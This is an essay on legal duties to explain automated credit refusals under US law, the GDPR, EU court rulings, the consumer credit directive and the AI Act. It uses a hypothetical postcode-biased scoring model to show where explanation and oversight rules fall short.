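In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which oversees the rule, stated that using a complex algorithm does not exempt a lender from the duty to give reasons. The Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, but guidance only interprets this duty, which comes from the act and the regulation.

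The applicant has no way to check the reason she is given, which weakens this otherwise demanding requirement. If the lender wrongly cites her defaults, the reason will seem plausible because she has defaulted twice. The lender may not know the notice is wrong either, if it relied on an explanation tool that identified the wrong factor.

### What European data protection law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. It makes exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that the law authorises. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

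Lenders often buy scores from other companies. For years this left a gap, because the lender could say it didn't know how the score worked and the scoring company could say it hadn't refused anyone. The Court of Justice closed much of the gap in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21). After a bank refused her a loan, a woman asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score, but it would describe the method only in general terms. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. An employee's signature on the refusal therefore doesn't settle whether Article 22 applies, though how much reliance counts as strong is still open to argument.

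The Court went further in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) in 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Giving her a complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how much different data would have changed the result might be. If the company claims that the information contains trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to a data protection authority or a court, which decides how much she may see.

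This is close to a right to a faithful explanation, and it applies even when the decision is correct. In the loan case, an honest answer could be that the lender would still have refused her without the defaults, but would have approved her with them if she had lived across town. Those two facts reveal the faulty rule. The lender only needs to rerun the model on altered copies of her file to find them.

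But the lender chooses which changes to report. It may also be true that the model would have approved her if she had earned €600 more a month. That answer would give her a useful target but hide the role of her postcode. The ruling is too recent for anyone to be sure how strictly national courts will treat such an answer.

Consumers applying for loans now have further rights under Directive 2023/2225, which member states were due to apply from 20 November 2026. If a creditworthiness assessment involved automated processing, the consumer can ask for a clear explanation of it and can ask a person to review it. This applies even if an employee made the final decision. A review could still end in the same refusal, this time because of the defaults, and would not change the model's rule.

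### The AI Act in December 2026

The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems. These include systems for the uses listed in its Annex III, such as credit scoring, as the law firm Paul, Weiss notes in *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. Most of these duties were to apply from August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them a few days before that date because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

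| Part of the AI Act | Date of application |
|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices (most of them) | 2 February 2025 |
| General date for provisions without a date of their own | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties, including human oversight, for uses in Annex III such as credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Deadline for existing high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

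Article 14, on human oversight, is among the postponed duties. Holistic AI's *Article 14* explains that the company providing a system must enable its human overseers to understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias and spot "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". A refusal that matches the lender's policy does not fall into any of those three categories, so an overseer who looks at one case at a time has little reason to question it. Reviewers also often fail to notice bad reasons even when the reasons are shown to them. Another difficulty, which Laux and Ruschemeier point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, is that the act divides responsibility for automation bias unevenly between the companies that provide systems and the organisations that use them. Article 14 also does not entitle the applicant to ask for anything.

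Article 86 of the AI Act lets people ask an organisation for a clear explanation when it has based a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III (official text, AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The decision does not have to be wrong, but it must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

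It is doubtful that anyone can use this right in December 2026. The amended timetable, in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, sets no separate date for Article 86, so on the wording Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the provisions that classify an Annex III system as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. The most natural reading is that the right is in force but there are no systems for it to cover yet, though a court might decide that it covers a system simply because Annex III lists it.

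Some systems may be exempt for much longer. If a provider puts a high-risk system on the market before the new date, the act applies only once the design changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2030. The exemption also covers later copies of the same model. A private lender could therefore buy a scoring model in 2029 and owe no explanation under Article 86 if the provider first sold it in 2027. Retraining on new data can give a model a different rule, but it is unclear whether that would count as a change of design. The campaign group European Digital Rights warns in *The AI Omnibus* (2026) that the delay encourages companies to release systems before the deadline.

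Even when it fully applies, Article 86 may not reveal that the model relied on the postcode. It requires an account of the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". If the model recommends refusal and an employee confirms it after finding two recent defaults, the lender could reply that the system made a recommendation and that the defaults were the main element. Both statements would be true, but they would not disclose what the model relied on. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer federation BEUC, takes a stricter view and argues that the information must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. The lender's reply would probably not meet that standard.

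Article 86 also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. Since the GDPR and the consumer credit directive both cover loan refusals, Article 86 may add little for this applicant. It should matter more in areas like recruitment, where an employer uses a system's output but a person really makes the decision.

### Can a lender know the actual reason?

The strictest of these duties assume that the lender can find out what its model relied on. Boris Babic and Glenn Cohen dispute this in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"* (2023). They argue that popular post hoc tools, which they call "insincere-by-design", don't reveal the actual reasons for a decision. They add that the explanations these tools produce don't help people plan and can't support moral or legal judgements such as blame. A law that demands such explanations would reassure people without informing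 them. They prefer models that people can read directly, and want lawmakers to admit that these may sometimes be less accurate.

The objection is serious when a lender uses a simple formula to approximate the model's behaviour around one applicant and copies the largest term into a letter. If people in her postcode default more often than average, the formula may attribute the postcode's effect to the defaults. The objection is weaker against the kind of answer the Court of Justice suggested, in which the lender changes the address and runs the model again, because this tests the model directly. The result can help the applicant plan, and it shows one thing that made a difference. Babic and Cohen are right that it can't show that the postcode ought to count.

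Aziz Huq's *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) challenges a different idea in European law, that people should be able to insist that a human make the decision. Huq considers several justifications, including accuracy, participation and the value of individual reasons, finds that none supports a general right, and proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" instead.

This would help people whom a badly built model misjudges, but calibration in the statistical sense would not expose the postcode rule. Suppose that 20% of applicants from the postcode have two recent defaults, and 60% of those would fail to repay. Of the other 80%, 10% would fail to repay. The overall rate is

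0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.20

A model that gives everyone in the postcode a 20% risk is perfectly calibrated there, because exactly 20% of them would fail to repay. If the lender refuses anyone above 15%, it refuses both the applicant and her neighbour. Huq wants calibration to cover due process and discrimination as well. Under that definition, a court would have to look at which factors the model used, and the lender would again have to explain them.

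### Who would ask?

Most of these duties arise when someone is refused, and several arise only if that person asks for reasons. The table shows how the postcode model affects four kinds of applicant.

| | Two recent defaults | No recent defaults |
|---|---|---|
| **Postcode the model refuses** | Refused, correctly | Refused, wrongly |
| **Postcode the model approves** | Approved, wrongly | Approved, correctly |

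Applicants in the second row are unlikely to complain. American lenders don't have to send them reasons, and Article 86 covers only people who feel that a decision has harmed them. Approved applicants do have the GDPR right of access, but people who have just received a loan seldom ask how the lender's model works. The lender will notice the wrong approvals when those borrowers stop paying, but it won't learn why the model approved them from the missed payments alone.

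In the first row, an honest notice would alert both people. If the lender sends a false notice that blames defaults, the person with a clean record will know it is false. The person with two defaults will probably believe it, so the false reason is least likely to be detected where the decision is correct. A program that drafts each letter from the applicant's own file could mislead even the neighbour with the clean record. It might tell him that he has a short credit history, which could be true and would sound like a reason, even though it is not a ground for refusal under the lender's policy.

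An authority that can act without a complaint has a better chance of finding reasons that refusal letters left out. European data protection authorities can open investigations on their own initiative. The amended AI Act also gives bodies that protect fundamental rights access to documents that organisations must keep about their systems, but the duties to create most of those documents do not apply to credit scoring until December 2027. With access to the model, an investigator could take a few hundred past refusals, change only the postcode, and count how many become approvals. In each of those cases, the refusal letter should have mentioned where the applicant lives.
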